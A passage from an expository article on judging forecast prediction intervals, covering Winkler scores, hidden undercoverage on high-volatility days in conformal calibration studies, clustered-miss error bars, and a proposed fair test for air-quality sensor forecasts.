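Two methods with the same coverage and average width can still differ in quality. On the ten datasets above, TiRex's own quantiles and adaptive conformal inference both covered 80%, with average widths of 0.39 and 0.38, but TiRex's intervals were better placed. The Winkler scores were 0.59 and 0.69, respectively. Subtracting the width leaves penalties of 0.20 and 0.31 for outcomes outside the intervals, so the adaptive method's misses were on average about one and a half times as large as TiRex's.

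The Winkler score captures this, but modified versions can change the ranking. Schweizer and colleagues multiply the penalty for misses by a factor that grows as coverage falls below their accepted minimum. At 80% coverage in a test with 10,000 cases, each miss counts about 2.6 times as much as in the ordinary score. With 100 cases the factor is about 1.7, because the accepted minimum is lower. The modified score suits a user who cares most about reaching 90%, but it favours calibrated methods more than the ordinary score would and makes tests of different sizes hard to compare.

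### What an average can hide

Suppose the sensor's intervals cover 95% of outcomes on six days of the week and 60% on the seventh, when people burn wood. Average coverage is

(6 × 95 + 60) / 7 = 90%.

Yet 57% of all misses fall on that one day. A method with 88% coverage every day would look worse in a table of averages, but a city that issues smoke warnings would probably prefer it.

This happens with real data, even under online calibration. Han and Lin (2026), in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, forecast the next day's gap between the highest and lowest price of 11 exchange-traded funds from 2012 to 2025. They used a linear model and adaptive conformal inference with the latest 250 errors, about a year of trading. The nominal 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes overall, but 75.8% on the 156 days that followed a high reading of the VIX, an index of expected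 stock market volatility. In a separate panel of 50 stocks, coverage was 90.0% overall and 77.6% on those days.

The cause was the calibration memory, which holds the latest 250 errors and, after a long calm period, contains few or none from the previous crisis. Han and Lin tested this by changing only which past errors the method could use, keeping the forecaster and the update rule the same. The table shows coverage, width and Winkler score for the 11 funds on the high-VIX days.

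| Past errors used | Coverage | Width | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 250 | 76% | 0.026 | 0.087 |
| Fewer, all recent | 78% | 0.029 | 0.084 |
| Recent, plus older ones from any period | 77% | 0.027 | 0.086 |
| Recent, plus older ones from similar markets | 85% | 0.035 | 0.074 |
| Recent, plus all older ones from similar markets | 90% | 0.042 | 0.069 |

The three middle rows use the same number of errors, so the difference in their results comes from which errors they use. The last row has no memory limit and serves as a reference. The two controls are needed to tell whether older errors help in general or only when they come from similar markets.

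Han and Lin grouped days by the previous day's VIX, which a forecaster knows in advance. Grouping by the outcome is less fair, but it can show large differences between methods on the same hours. In Agrawal and O'Sullivan's tests, a standard linear benchmark had the average coverage closest to nominal, at 89.3%, but it covered 6% of prices above £200, compared with 71% for a quantile forest.

An average also depends on which cases remain in the test. Schweizer and colleagues drew 30 series from each of six datasets, then discarded 50 of the 180 because at least two of their models predicted the test period badly. This stopped very wide intervals around useless forecasts from dominating the averages. But a severe shift produces bad forecasts in the test period, so the remaining series probably make all the methods look more robust than they are.

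### Why clustered misses make error bars too small

The usual standard error for coverage assumes independent misses. If C is the coverage, n the number of outcomes and r the average correlation between two outcomes' misses, the variance of measured coverage is

C(1 − C)/n × (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Even a small r matters when n is large, because it applies to every pair of outcomes. The 156 stress days and 11 funds give 1,716 outcomes. At 76% coverage, the standard error is 1 percentage point if r = 0 and 6 points if r = 0.02.

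Han and Lin's own estimate is about that large. They used a block bootstrap, which repeatedly builds an artificial history by drawing stretches of 20 consecutive trading days from the real one. Each stretch includes all the funds, so the artificial histories keep both the runs of misses and the tendency of funds to miss on the same day. The 95% interval for the difference in coverage between stress days and other days ran from −28 to −4 points, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 6 points. The 1,716 outcomes therefore carried about as much information as 50 independent ones.

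The market became stressed only 13 times in the whole period. More funds, or more sensors in the same city, can't make up for a lack of crises or winters.

Comparisons between methods can be more precise than the coverage figures, because two methods often miss on the same days. One should therefore draw the same blocks for both methods and calculate the difference in score for each draw. For the 11 funds, adding older errors from similar markets lowered the stress-day Winkler score by 0.014, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.028. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

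### The best case for each side

The argument for calibration is that no neural method reliably gets its own error level right, but measuring that level takes only some observed outcomes and a little arithmetic. Calibration works with any of the three methods. It corrected dropout intervals that covered only half as many outcomes as they should, and electricity price intervals that were too wide as well as too narrow. It can also add intervals to a model that has none. On this view, conformal prediction complements neural uncertainty methods, and comparing "conformal" with "ensemble" makes little sense because one can calibrate the ensemble.

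Some claims for conformal methods go too far. Heurich and colleagues write that their wrapper around ARIMA, a classical statistical model, still beats most pretrained forecasters. But in their summary of results, it beats the built-in quantiles of only one of the six forecasters on the ten datasets and none on the 22. They also name finite-sample guarantees as an advantage of conformal methods, but they acknowledge that RareCP breaks a condition of their own analysis because it learns its search rule from the same errors that it later uses for calibration.

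One argument for better neural uncertainty estimates is that a calibration step usually learns only one or two numbers from past errors. It can use them to widen every interval, but not to predict which hours will have large errors. In the British power price data, most spikes still fell outside the intervals after recalibration, but combining the network with two other models covered most of them. The combination worked because the quantile forest kept past spikes among its possible outcomes, while the network had learned a smooth upper tail.

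However, nobody can tell from the old data whether a network's spread will grow in the right places after a change, and a misleading spread can lower coverage by 15 points, as the weekly series above show. Some calibration methods also vary the width, as Han and Lin's memory of similar markets does, but this requires the new conditions to resemble something in the past.

The evidence favours calibrating a network whose predicted spread tracks its errors over relying on either calibration or such a network alone. It is still unclear how much each contributes under a real distribution shift, and existing comparisons rarely provide enough information to calculate this.

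### A specification for a fair test

For the city's sensors, a fair test could look like this:

1. Build quantile, dropout and ensemble intervals from networks of the same design. Include a noise term in the dropout and ensemble intervals.
2. Train each network once on the summer data, and train a second copy again every month as outcomes arrive.
3. Test each version raw, with calibration on old data only, and with the same online correction. With three methods and two training schedules, this makes 18 combinations.
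4. Give every method the same total number of outcomes, with the same delay. Let the raw methods train on the data that the others set aside for calibration.
5. Choose all settings and groups, such as humid hours or cold days, before opening the test data. Keep every sensor in the results, including those with bad predictions.
6. Report coverage, mean and median width, and the ordinary Winkler score, both overall and for each group. Count infinite intervals separately.
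7. Calculate error bars by resampling whole weeks with all sensors together, and use the same weeks for every method.
8. Repeat the test over several winters and in several cities.
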